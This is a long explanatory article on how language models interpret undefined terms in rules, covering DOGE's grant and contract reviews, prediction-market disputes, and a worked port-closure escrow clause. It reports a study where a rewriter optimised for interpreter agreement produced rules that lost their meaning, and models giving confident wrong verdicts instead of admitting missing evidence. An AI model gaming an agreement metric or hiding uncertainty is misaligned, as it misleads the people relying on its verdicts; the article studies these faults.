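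The judge and the plaintiffs chose these examples to make a point, so the examples show that such mistakes happened but not how often. The totals don't give an error rate for ChatGPT either. Fox merged its answers with the staff ratings into one list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, and counted everything staff had flagged at any level as a "Yes". He and a colleague, Nathan Cavanaugh, also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and marked them for termination unless they fitted the administration's priorities. Only about 40 grants survived, so a "No" from ChatGPT protected very few projects. Fox sent the termination notices himself. Nobody had decided what DEI covered, so there were no agreed correct labels to count errors against.

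In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. SDNY Blog quotes the judge's reply: "There is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, the government had to withdraw its termination letters but did not have to pay the grants immediately.

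The ruling is about limits on government, so it does not decide who bears the loss when a private escrow program misreads a word. A careful written definition of DEI would not have made the terminations lawful, because McMahon objected to selecting grants by viewpoint at all, but it would have given McDonald something to check the labels against.

### Contracts outside "direct patient care"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no background in health care, wrote a program to find contracts the department could cancel. He finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the resulting list of more than 2,000 contracts.

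Lavingia instructed an older OpenAI model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag the others as "munchable". ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that they listed many aspects of care but left the model to decide what counted as "critical" medical equipment or "core medical/benefits". The model flagged several contracts for internet service. The stated reason in one case was that the connection was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care".

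That is one possible reading of "directly", based on how close a service is to the patient. Another is based on whether care could continue without the service. Experts who spoke to ProPublica preferred something like the second, since doctors and nurses need a great deal of support to treat patients. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the internet contract, and the prompt did not specify which one to use.

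Other faults had little to do with definitions. The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, although OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for. He also had the model extract the value of each contract, which was already in public databases. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

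For one contract, the model returned "not found" for every field it was supposed to extract, but still returned "munchable" on the grounds that there was no evidence of essential medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. If the model had been able to return "not enough evidence", the program could have set this contract aside.

Lavingia admitted to mistakes but said people vetted the list before the VA cancelled any contracts. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA also said its own experts and senior staff reviewed each decision. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, but the VA has not published its reasons, so the model's part in those decisions is unknown.

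### How the wording shaped the verdicts

A language model that must begin its answer with "Yes." or "No." cannot ask what an unclear instruction means, as a person could, so it applies some meaning from its training without stating it. Fox could have read all 1,162 explanations and still had to guess the definition behind them. He testified that DEI covered any grant about a particular minority group, which he took to mean any ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion. The plastics history and the flap books don't meet that definition either. ChatGPT's labels for them were wrong even by Fox's own definition because he had not included it in the prompt.

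The words around an undefined term also affect the verdict. The executive order asked agencies to list those who had received money "to provide or advance" DEI programmes, and NEH staff looked for grants that promoted DEI. But Fox asked whether a description related to DEI "at all". A history of racial discrimination relates to DEI even if it advances no programme, and almost any two subjects can be related with enough effort. If the escrow program asked whether a closure related at all to severe weather, a port that shut for crane repairs after last month's storm would qualify, and the buyer would lose $50,000.

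Another cause, McMahon suggests, is that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but the wording alone would explain many of the answers. In the VA review, Lavingia's prompt also left DEI undefined, yet the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first pages of a contract are unlikely to mention such things. So an undefined term does not always produce too many flags. The result also depends on how broadly the question is worded and what text the model is given.

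Prompts also change as their writers correct mistakes. ProPublica found that every clarification added to Lavingia's prompt in response to an earlier error concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that a previous version was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have added a correction for a contract the model had wrongly flagged, such as the one for ceiling lifts.

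The same could happen to the escrow if only one side maintains the prompt. Suppose the supplier's lawyer runs the interpreter on past storms and, whenever it wrongly refuses to pay, adds a sentence to the prompt. A revision that prevents four missed triggers saves $40,000, but one false trigger costs $50,000. A lawyer who reads only the refusals will not notice if the revision causes one. The buyer and the supplier together need to review payments as well as refusals.

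### Ambiguity collapse

Both reviews are examples of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call ambiguity collapse. The researchers also describe a US insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", in which Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to ChatGPT. It gave an unqualified yes, as if this were a plain fact about English, but gave the opposite answer with other prompts. "Landscaping" could mean changing how land looks, maintaining its plants or altering the environment more generally. Judges normally compare such definitions and defend one of them in a published opinion, which other courts can criticise or overturn.

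A person who makes such a choice usually handles a limited number of files, but a model is always available, so the reading it usually gives can spread across thousands of decisions. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, people are also more inclined to treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they would discuss a coworker's opinion.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that a model must often choose a single meaning to be useful. An escrow interpreter that listed three senses of "closed" without giving a verdict would never release any money. They object when the choice does harm, for example when it hides a value judgment from the person relying on it or makes a borderline case look clear. A hiring manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" candidate may get a name without learning whether the model gave most weight to productivity, leadership or teamwork.

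The objection is stronger for public decisions than for private ones. No single official is entitled to settle what "harmful" means for everybody, and a model's developer is even less entitled to do so. But the buyer and supplier are free to decide what "closed" means in their own contract, as long as they notice that the word needs defining.

### Measuring how far interpreters disagree

One way to find such words is to give several interpreters the same rule and the same facts and see where they disagree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale in a study of Constitutional AI. In this training method, a model judges responses against a list of written principles, and those judgments shape how the trained model behaves. If the principles are unclear, the training signal is inconsistent.

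He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude and turned each into a rule, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. The researchers tried all 56 rules on 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations in the test set, then ran the five most disputed rules on the full set.

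They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give the answer y, and the sum runs over the possible answers, in this case yes and no. If all five models agree, the entropy is 0. If they split 4–1, it is 0.72. If they split 3–2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32, or about 0.97. The maximum is 1, for an even split. The entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so five models that make the same mistake also score 0.

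For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The most disputed rule required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models disagreed on it in 94% of conversations, and its average entropy was 0.81, higher than if they had split 4–1 every time.

This is likely because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a soup recipe, it is unclear whether a reply that sticks to soup "clearly recognizes" anybody's rights. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies to the situation. The models in this test were medium-sized, and newer ones may agree more often. But even a much better model could only guess how the rule's writers wanted it to apply to soup recipes.

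He and his colleagues also tested how the models read a rule when given no instructions on interpreting it. They had each model judge every case twice more, once under a narrow instruction to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and once under a broad instruction to serve the rule's purpose even against its literal text. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, all five models' original verdicts matched the broad reading more often on average. The results varied by rule, and for a few rules, including one against offending non-western cultural traditions, most models leaned towards the narrow reading.

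A prompt without guidance on interpretation therefore leaves the model to follow its default lean. In the case of the supplier with no ship due until the 20th, the wording favours payment but the purpose may not, so that lean could decide who gets the $50,000.

### Telling the model how to read a rule

The simplest remedy is to keep the rule as written and add an instruction on how to interpret it. He and colleagues wrote 12 of these instructions, based on principles that American judges use to read statutes. They included the narrow and broad instructions, one to treat any list in a rule as complete, and one to assume that every word adds to the meaning. The five models then judged the 5,000 conversations again under each instruction. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

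| What the reply must do | No instruction | Best of the 12 | Worst of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

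Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. Treating lists as complete worked best for the rules on equality and human control but had no effect on the rule on caution. An instruction can also create disagreement about cases that were previously clear. For the rule on humanity's benefit, only the instruction that every word adds meaning reduced existing disagreement by more than it added. Even the best results left a lot of disagreement. An average of 0.55 is what a 4–1 split in three-quarters of the conversations would produce.

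A builder who adds such an instruction should therefore test several on the actual clause. For the escrow, "follow the ordinary meaning of the words" would help with the supplier who had no ship due, but not with the port that turned away 70% of its ships, because the ordinary meaning of "substantially" does not settle that case.

### Rewriting the rule itself

He and colleagues also used a model to rewrite rules to reduce disagreement. Their set-up was different, so the results are not directly comparable with those above. They used a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, to represent 12 interpreters by judging each conversation under all 12 instructions. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers tried two ways of guiding it.

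In the prompt-based version, the smaller model received the rule and three conversations on which the interpreters had disagreed. It drafted ten revisions, the software kept the one with the lowest entropy on a separate set of conversations, and the process repeated for up to ten rounds. In the other version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it mostly for agreement among the interpreters and less for staying close to the original text. This version produced the best rewrites. The entropies below are averages over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

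| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
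| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissenter among 12 gives an entropy of 0.414. The entropy for the rule on overall threats started at about the level that one dissenter in every conversation would give and ended at the level that one dissenter in 8% of conversations would give.

The first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a ban. A soup recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so it clearly satisfies the ban, as does any other text that never raises the subject. People who draft conditions can use the same method, but it changes what the rule requires. A reply that describes slavery without comment satisfies the ban but arguably fails the original duty. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for each of these five rewrites a majority saw no substantial shift in meaning. However, their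 average score for the rule on torture and slavery was only 0.43, on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved).

### When everyone agrees on the wrong meaning

The prompt-based version had no reward for staying close to the original, and its rewrites strayed further from it. The rule about long-term risks became a demand that every reply include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the seven reviewers gave this rewrite an average score of −0.86. In four of the five cases, no majority found that the prompt-based version had preserved the meaning.

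He and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes interpretations more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended, and they recommend human review at the end. An escrow clause could have the same problem. If a model rewrote "substantially closed because of severe weather" as "the port's website displayed the word 'closed'", every interpreter would return the same verdict, but a $50,000 payment would depend on whoever updates the website.

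Most bad rewrites will be hard to spot. A model might change "because of severe weather" to "during severe weather", which is easier to judge and looks like a small edit. The strike that began at 06:00, six hours before the storm, would then trigger the payment. The interpreters would all agree that the port was closed during the storm, so entropy would be low and would not reveal the error.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues disagree more deeply with this approach. They argue that when models split over what benefits humanity, the split reflects a question on which reasonable people differ, and that rewriting the rule until the models agree only hides the choice. They would be more worried if all the models had agreed from the start, because a shared bias would then look like the one correct reading. He and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that lawmakers sometimes leave a statute open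 so that people with different aims can vote for it or so it can adapt to new circumstances.

Contract parties sometimes do the same, and a builder who insists on defining every word may discover that they never fully agreed. That is awkward, but an automatic payment will eventually require them to settle the disagreement, which is much easier to do before $50,000 is at stake.

Even someone who accepts the objection can use the measurements to find questions for people to answer. The parties could run their clause on past storms under several interpretive instructions and read only the files on which the verdicts differ. They would not need all 12 instructions, because He and colleagues found that three or four accounted for most of the disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar practice in content moderation, where a model applies several paraphrases of one policy and conflicting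 verdicts go back to the people who wrote the policy.

### The port clause with its words defined

Suppose the buyer and supplier do this, and the disputed files include the closure at 48 knots, the strike and the port that turned away 70% of its ships. They keep the original sentence and add definitions beneath it:

- **Closed:** for at least 12 hours in some 24-hour period between 3 and 5 March, no berth that could unload the supplier's cargo accepted ships. Nobody needs to have issued an order.
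- **Severe weather:** gusts during the closure reached 50 knots. Gusts below 35 knots are never severe. In between, the weather was severe if it made work at the berths dangerous for ships, cranes or crews.
- **Because of:** the berths would have stayed open for enough of that period to avoid a closure if the weather had been calm.

They also state that the purpose is to compensate the supplier when weather stops the port from unloading cargo. They specify that this purpose helps to interpret unclear words but cannot override a definition that gives a clear answer.

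The definitions make clear that "closed" refers to ships at berths, not lorries at the gate. The parties have also replaced "substantially" with 12 hours and a type of berth. Code can check the hours and most of the gust readings. The model has to answer only two narrower questions: whether gusts between 35 and 50 knots made the work dangerous, and what would have happened in calm weather.

Some vagueness remains, because "dangerous" has no sharp boundary. The parties therefore add cases that they have already decided.

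| Facts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts reach 48 knots, and the harbour master shuts all berths on 4 March because the cranes are unsafe | Met | The weather made the work dangerous |
| Gusts reach 48 knots, and all berths are shut on 4 March for crane repairs planned in February | Not met | The berths would have been shut in calm weather |
| A storm with 55-knot gusts shuts the berths at 06:00 on 4 March, and a strike begins at 20:00 | Met | The weather alone kept them shut for 14 hours |
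| A strike shuts the berths from 06:00 until midnight on 4 March, and a storm with 55-knot gusts arrives at noon | Not met | The strike would have kept them shut anyway |
| Traffic software stops assigning berths for 14 hours in 52-knot gusts, and nobody signs an order | Met | The definition does not require an order |
| The port turns away 70% of ships in 52-knot gusts, but one suitable berth keeps working | Not met | A suitable berth still accepted ships |
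| A storm with 52-knot gusts shuts all berths on 4 March, and the supplier has no ship due until the 20th | Met | The definitions are clear, so the purpose cannot override them |

The first four rows form two pairs. Within each pair, the weather is the same but the cause of the closure differs, which shows the interpreter what to look for. Without the third row, a model might learn from the fourth that any mention of a strike means "not met". The table includes both verdicts because a list of only payments could bias the interpreter, as Lavingia's corrections did.

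If the buyer objects to the last row, which pays $50,000 to a supplier who lost nothing, the parties have found a disagreement before signing and can add a requirement that a ship was due. They probably would not have found it by discussing the phrase "substantially closed".

Using decided cases is promising, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest having a model compare a new case with allowed and prohibited examples to see which it is more like, much as judges reason from precedent, but they offer this as speculation. A study by He and colleagues tested instructions and rewrites, not lists of decided cases. The parties should treat their table as a draft and test it on closures it doesn't include.

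When the program runs, it can give the model the definitions, the purpose and the table, and ask the narrow question of whether the berths would have accepted ships if the weather had been calm. It can also ask which decided case is closest to the new one. The model's answer may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but it gives the losing party something specific to dispute. If the model compares a new closure to the crane repairs, the supplier can reply that nobody had planned any repairs.

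The definition of "because of" still has a gap. Suppose a storm and a strike both begin at 06:00 on 4 March, and either alone would have shut the berths all day. The strike would have kept the berths shut even in calm weather, so the definition gives "not met", but the supplier could fairly say that the storm was enough. The parties can decide this case now and add it as another row, or write that such cases go to a person.

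## Supplying evidence and deciding what its absence means

Even with "closed" and "because of" defined, the interpreter can judge only the documents in its file. The program will do something with the $50,000 even if the decisive document never arrives, so the parties have to agree on how documents get into the file and what happens if that one is missing.

### How documents reach the file

A program can search the web, read a source that the parties named in advance, or accept documents that the parties submit.

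Searching can turn up evidence that nobody anticipated. Kota's system ran one fixed query per question. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a more elaborate process, in which a model rewrites the question with explicit dates, a search service such as Perplexity finds pages, and a model extracts the facts and answers. Any search can return the wrong document, such as a notice from a port with the same name. A search service that supplies only an extract may also report that the berths closed at 06:00 but omit the next sentence, which says that they reopened at 11:00. Chainlink's software downloads the full pages, but that helps only if the program passes all of the text to the model, which the one at Veterans Affairs did not do.

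Naming a source in advance prevents arguments about where to look, but the source may still be late, go offline or change. A port might publish a provisional log on 5 March and a corrected one on 7 March, and a program that saved the first would keep using it. The clause should specify which version counts, and the program should keep a timestamped copy of what it read.

Submitted documents can include records that no search would find, such as a terminal's own berth records. Each party will send whatever helps its case, so both need the right to add to the file. Even a complete file can be hard to interpret correctly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which the model must first work out which figures to use from real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

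### Confused dates and forecasts

A news article can involve the dates of the event, publication, last revision and retrieval by the program. Time zones can also change the date. Bloomberg Government's *White House Orders Furloughed Workers to Return to Work Thursday* (2025) carries a time stamp of 3:40 a.m. on 13 November in UTC, the international reference time, when it was still 10:40 p.m. on 12 November in Washington. A program that kept only the UTC date would put the report on the wrong day, and a large bet depended on that difference.

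A model can also mistake a forecast for a report that something has happened. Michael Saylor, the executive chairman of the bitcoin-holding company Strategy, told investors on an earnings call that the company would "probably sell some Bitcoin", according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026). Strategy did sell some later, but his remark was not evidence that the sale had happened. A program that stores each document's publication time can catch many such mistakes, because a document published on 3 March can't report what happened on 4 March.

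Chainlink tested its system on 1,660 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain and settles through UMA. Each question had attracted more than $100,000 in trading. Using GPT-4o, the system matched the recorded outcome 89.3% of the time.

| Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sports | 99.7% |
| Cryptocurrency | 85.0% |
| Politics | 84.3% |

Chainlink sells oracle services, so it has an interest in a good result, and it does not mention excluding pages published after a market had settled. The differences between categories are more informative than the average, which would rise if the test included more football. The winner of a game appears on an official page soon after the game ends. The system did worse when it had to count events or put them in order, as in "Did Elon Musk tweet about Dogecoin more than 3 times in March?"

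Chainlink attributes part of this to the model's poor ability to tell when its sources were written. Adding explicit dates to the question helped, though Chainlink gives no figure for the improvement. GPT-4o is now old, and current models probably handle dates better. Chainlink's other explanation is that journalists seldom record counts or exact sequences because few readers want them, and a better model can't fix that. A journalist writing about the port will probably report that a storm shut it, but not for how many hours.

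### When it happened and when somebody confirmed it

Conditions often fail to distinguish whether something happened, when it happened, and when somebody confirmed it. People usually don't notice because confirmation comes soon after the event. In two Polymarket disputes, the deadline fell between the event and its confirmation.

In November 2025 traders bet on the day the US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill late on 12 November, and the same day the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Reopening Departments and Agencies* that the new law "ends the shutdown". But under the market's rule, which the trading site Struct reproduces, the winning date was the first day on which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, announced that the government was not shut down. The rule named OPM's Operating Status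 page as the source.

OPM changed that page on 13 November. Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025), in *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama*, report that the odds on 12 November peaked at 97%, fell to 72% by 11 p.m. and dropped to 1% at midnight. Polymarket had put up a banner telling traders to read the rules, and Squiffs and Capozzalo have limited sympathy for those who didn't. The political economist Andrew Hall, writing in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, instead blames the slow website for the losses of traders who had correctly predicted the end of the shutdown. Both points hold, because the market was resolved according to its rule, but the rule measured something other than what many traders thought they were betting on.

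An interpreter with a search tool could have read every document it found correctly here and still given the wrong date. The Office of Personnel Management (2025) also sent agencies a memo saying that the president had signed legislation restoring their funding. California Insider dates what appears to be the same memo to 12 November. The answer is 12 November if the memo counts as an announcement by OPM, but 13 November if only the status page counts. The rule's last sentence favours the page, but a model that received only the memo would have had no evidence of the later date.

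In the Strategy dispute, by contrast, the published rule was about the event. Traders bet on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May 2026, New York time. On 1 June the company filed a report with the US financial regulator. Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 32 bitcoin sold between 26 and 31 May, for $2.5 million, and gives its figures as of 4 p.m. on 31 May. Strategy therefore sold the bitcoin before the deadline but disclosed the sale the day after.

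After the news came out, the price of a "Yes" share implied odds of about 80%, according to Galaxy (2026), a financial firm. At 1 p.m. on 1 June, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell below one cent, and after two challenges and a final vote the market settled as "No". Galaxy calls the note a retroactive change to the rules. It held "Yes" shares, so it had a financial interest in that view, but the view is supported by the original wording, which did not require anyone to announce the sale by the deadline.

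The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports the other side's argument that the public could not have known of the sale until the deadline had passed. A market that waits for later disclosures may also never be able to close, because a company could reveal a May sale in July. That is a good reason to write a confirmation deadline into the rule at the start, but a poor reason to add one after people have bet. ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules* (2026) reports that two traders have sued Polymarket in New York over the change.

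| | Shutdown | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The president signed the funding bill | The company sold 32 bitcoin |
| When | 12 November | 26 to 31 May |
| When the named source confirmed it | 13 November | 1 June |
| Date used in the published rule | Confirmation | Event |
| Date used in the settlement | Confirmation | Confirmation |

A language model would not have prevented the Strategy dispute, because its answer would have depended on when it was asked, and each answer would have been a sensible reading of what it had received. At midnight on 31 May, it would have found no sale. On the morning of 1 June, given the filing, it should have returned "met". After 1 p.m., with Polymarket's note added to its instructions, it would probably have returned "not met".

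Galaxy proposes that every market state at the outset whether the event or its confirmation counts, and what evidence is acceptable. A builder can also write two dates into the condition, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. The escrow parties could agree that the closure must fall between 3 and 5 March, with proof accepted until 19 March. The supplier then doesn't lose a valid claim because the port was slow to confirm the closure, and the buyer knows when the matter will end.

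### How models do on disputed questions

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) studied only Polymarket questions that someone had formally disputed. They gave five models web search and the market's rules, asked each model three times, and took the majority answer. On 259 markets, the best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final outcome 89.58% of the time. Qwen Max agreed 89.19% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 88.03%, and a search version of GPT-4o 71.43%.

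These figures are high for cases hard enough to start a dispute, but they are difficult to interpret. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision but did not block anything later, so a model could have found an article reporting how the market settled. Kota's system filtered its sources by date in code, which is better because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

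The final outcome is also a doubtful standard for grading a model. Holders of UMA's token decide disputes by vote, and Galaxy cites a Wall Street Journal finding that a voter had money in the market in roughly one dispute in five. Wen and colleagues themselves describe the backlash when a vote decided that Ukraine's president had not worn a "suit". A model that applied Strategy's original rule literally would be marked wrong in such a test. Agreement with the vote shows that a model can predict what UMA will decide, which is useful to a trader, but an escrow party wants to know whether the condition was met.

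Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones and gave four models twelve worked examples and only the rules and dates of each market. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 57% but caught only about a third of the disputed markets. GPT-4o scored 40%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from events, such as conflicting reports and late confirmations, and that the clarity of the rules matters little. The second conclusion is too strong, because the models may have missed gaps in the wording, and a gap causes no dispute until something happens that the wording doesn't cover. Strategy's rule looked clear while the company sold nothing, and the markets in the same series with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December settled as "Yes" without dispute. A builder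 shouldn't assume a clause is safe because a model approves it. Testing the clause on invented cases, including one where the proof arrives late, is a more direct check.

### Why the interpreter needs a third verdict

An interpreter that can return only "met" or "not met" has to return one of them even when a document is missing. It will usually return "not met", since the file contains no proof. But a missing log is a different finding from a log showing that the berths were open, and it may just mean that somebody forgot to attach the log.

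How much silence proves depends on how likely a record would be if the event had happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this with odds:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | closed) / P(silence | open)

Suppose the wind readings alone make a 12-hour closure 60% likely (odds of 1.5 to 1), and the port has posted no closure notice. If the port posts a notice for 95% of its closures and never posts one otherwise, the absence of a notice multiplies the odds by 0.05, and the probability falls to 7%. If it posts notices for only 30% of closures, the multiplier is 0.7 and the probability is still 51%. The interpreter can't tell how much a missing notice should count unless somebody supplies the port's record of posting them.

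When a condition concerns whether an announcement was made, silence can settle it. Struct reproduces the rule of a later market, which would pay "Yes" if OPM announced another shutdown by 31 January 2026 and "No" otherwise. If the deadline passes without an announcement, the answer is "No" and no evidence is missing. When the condition concerns the event itself, as the escrow's does, silence leaves the question open.

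In the Strategy dispute, UMA's voters could choose "No", "Yes" or "Too Early", which Crypto Valley Journal describes as the choice for rules that were too vague. An interpreter should answer "not enough evidence" only when facts are missing, not when the wording is vague, and should state which fact is missing and which document would supply it.

Offering the verdict doesn't ensure that a model will use it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and measures how often models answer wrongly when they should have admitted that they didn't know. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions that the model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its rate is 50%.

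Models can clearly learn restraint. In autumn 2026 the three lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. A year earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on a previous version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

The figures are a reason to check for this habit before choosing a model, but they can't replace a test on the actual task. The questions test what a model remembers, while an interpreter has to detect that a file lacks something. A model can also achieve a low rate by declining everything, which in the escrow would send every case to a person at $200 each. A builder can test for both faults by taking files with known answers, removing the decisive document from half of them, and counting how often the verdict changes to "not enough evidence".

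### The missing log for 4 March

Suppose the escrow program collects its file on 6 March. The port's logs for 3 and 5 March show the berths open throughout both days, so only a closure on 4 March could meet the condition. The log for 4 March is missing, but the file contains three other documents relevant to that day.

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weather station record for 4 March | Gusts reached 52 knots | Whether the berths shut |
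| Port notice posted on 3 March: all berths will close from 06:00 to 20:00 tomorrow | The port planned a 14-hour closure because of the storm | Whether it kept to the plan |
| News article of 5 March: "yesterday's storm shut the port" | The berths shut on 4 March because of the weather | For how long |

A carelessly written program can make either error. If the code reads the missing log as zero hours of closure, it returns "not met", and a valid claim becomes a missed trigger costing $10,000. If the model treats the notice as a report of what happened, it finds a closure of 14 hours and returns "met". But if the storm eased early and the berths reopened at 15:00, they were shut for only nine hours, and the payment is a $50,000 false trigger.

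The correct verdict is "not enough evidence", with a statement that the missing fact is how many hours the berths were shut on 4 March. Suppose someone who knows the port estimates from these documents that there is an 80% chance of a 12-hour closure. The expected loss would then be $10,000 from paying and $8,000 from withholding payment, while a review would cost $200.

The missing log may itself be evidence of a long closure. If storms that shut the port also tend to knock out its computers, the log might go missing on 10% of days with a long closure and 2% of other days. Its absence would then multiply the odds of a long closure by five, from 4 to 1 to 20 to 1, or about 95%. Paying would have an expected loss of about $2,400, compared with $9,500 for withholding, so paying looks better. But few builders will know these frequencies, and a system that paid $50,000 because a document was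 absent would be hard to defend to the buyer. The calculation mainly shows that treating every gap as a "no" can be badly wrong.

The parties therefore specify in writing what happens after the third verdict. The program keeps the money in escrow and requests the log from the port. If the log hasn't come within three days, the program sends the file to a person, who can approach the terminal operator. Suppose the operator's records arrive on 10 March and show that the berths were shut for 13 and a half hours, from 06:10 to 19:40. This meets the condition. The records arrived after the window of 3 to 5 March, but the closure fell within it, and the parties had agreed to accept evidence until 19 March.

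They also need a default in case no evidence arrives by then. They choose to return the money to the buyer, since a wrong payment costs five times as much as a wrong refusal and the supplier is the one with a reason to look for proof. The program should record this outcome as "not enough evidence, default applied" rather than "not met", so that anyone counting its errors later can distinguish cases where the port was open from cases where the log was lost. The default is still hard on a supplier who has a good claim but can't get the logs from the port in time. A supplier who knows that the port takes a month to release its logs should ask for a date later than 19 March before signing.

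## Testing whether verdicts are stable and correct

Even when the terms are defined and the file is complete, the interpreter may still return a wrong verdict, or one that changes when somebody rephrases the question. The parties can check for both faults before signing by running the escrow program on past and invented closures. They have to test stability and correctness separately, because a model that answers "not met" to every file is stable but wrong whenever the condition was met.

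### A test procedure for the escrow

The tests should focus on the two questions the definitions leave to the model: whether the gusts made the work dangerous and whether the berths would have stayed open in calm weather.

| Test | Example for the escrow | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | One notice gives wind as the only reason for closing, and another gives planned crane repairs | The file or instructions are faulty, or the model cannot do the task |
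| Borderline cases | In 44-knot gusts, one terminal stops work and its neighbour carries on | The definitions still leave the answer open |
| Repeated runs | The same file 20 times | The file is a near-tie that chance can decide |
| Reworded question | "Would ships have been able to berth if there had been no wind?" | The verdict depends on phrasing that nobody negotiated |
| Reversed question | "Would the berths have been shut even in calm weather?" | The model leans towards "yes" or "no", or mishandles negation |
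| Irrelevant change | A different supplier's name, or the same documents in another order | The verdict depends on something outside the clause |
| Relevant change | The same closure, with and without repairs planned in February | The model is missing the decisive fact |

Testing should start with clear cases, because a model that fails them can be rejected without further testing. Borderline cases have no agreed answer, so the parties should run each one repeatedly to check whether the verdict stays the same, and decide whether they can accept it. If a case has a 10% chance of getting the other verdict on any run, that verdict has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs.

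When the question is reversed, "yes" should become "no", while "not enough evidence" should stay the same. If a model answers "yes" to both versions, whoever writes the question can decide the outcome through its wording. Tests also need to change both irrelevant and relevant facts. If changing the supplier's name doesn't affect the verdict, the model may be reading the file carefully or ignoring it entirely, and the parties can only find out which by changing a relevant fact.

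### Nine ways to ask one question

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested models in this way on 138 scenarios that an earlier study had based on real insurance contracts. Each scenario gives a policy's definition of a kind of cover and describes a loss, and the reader decides whether the policy covers the loss. In the earlier study, 1,338 English speakers in the United States answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide", with about 30 answers per scenario.

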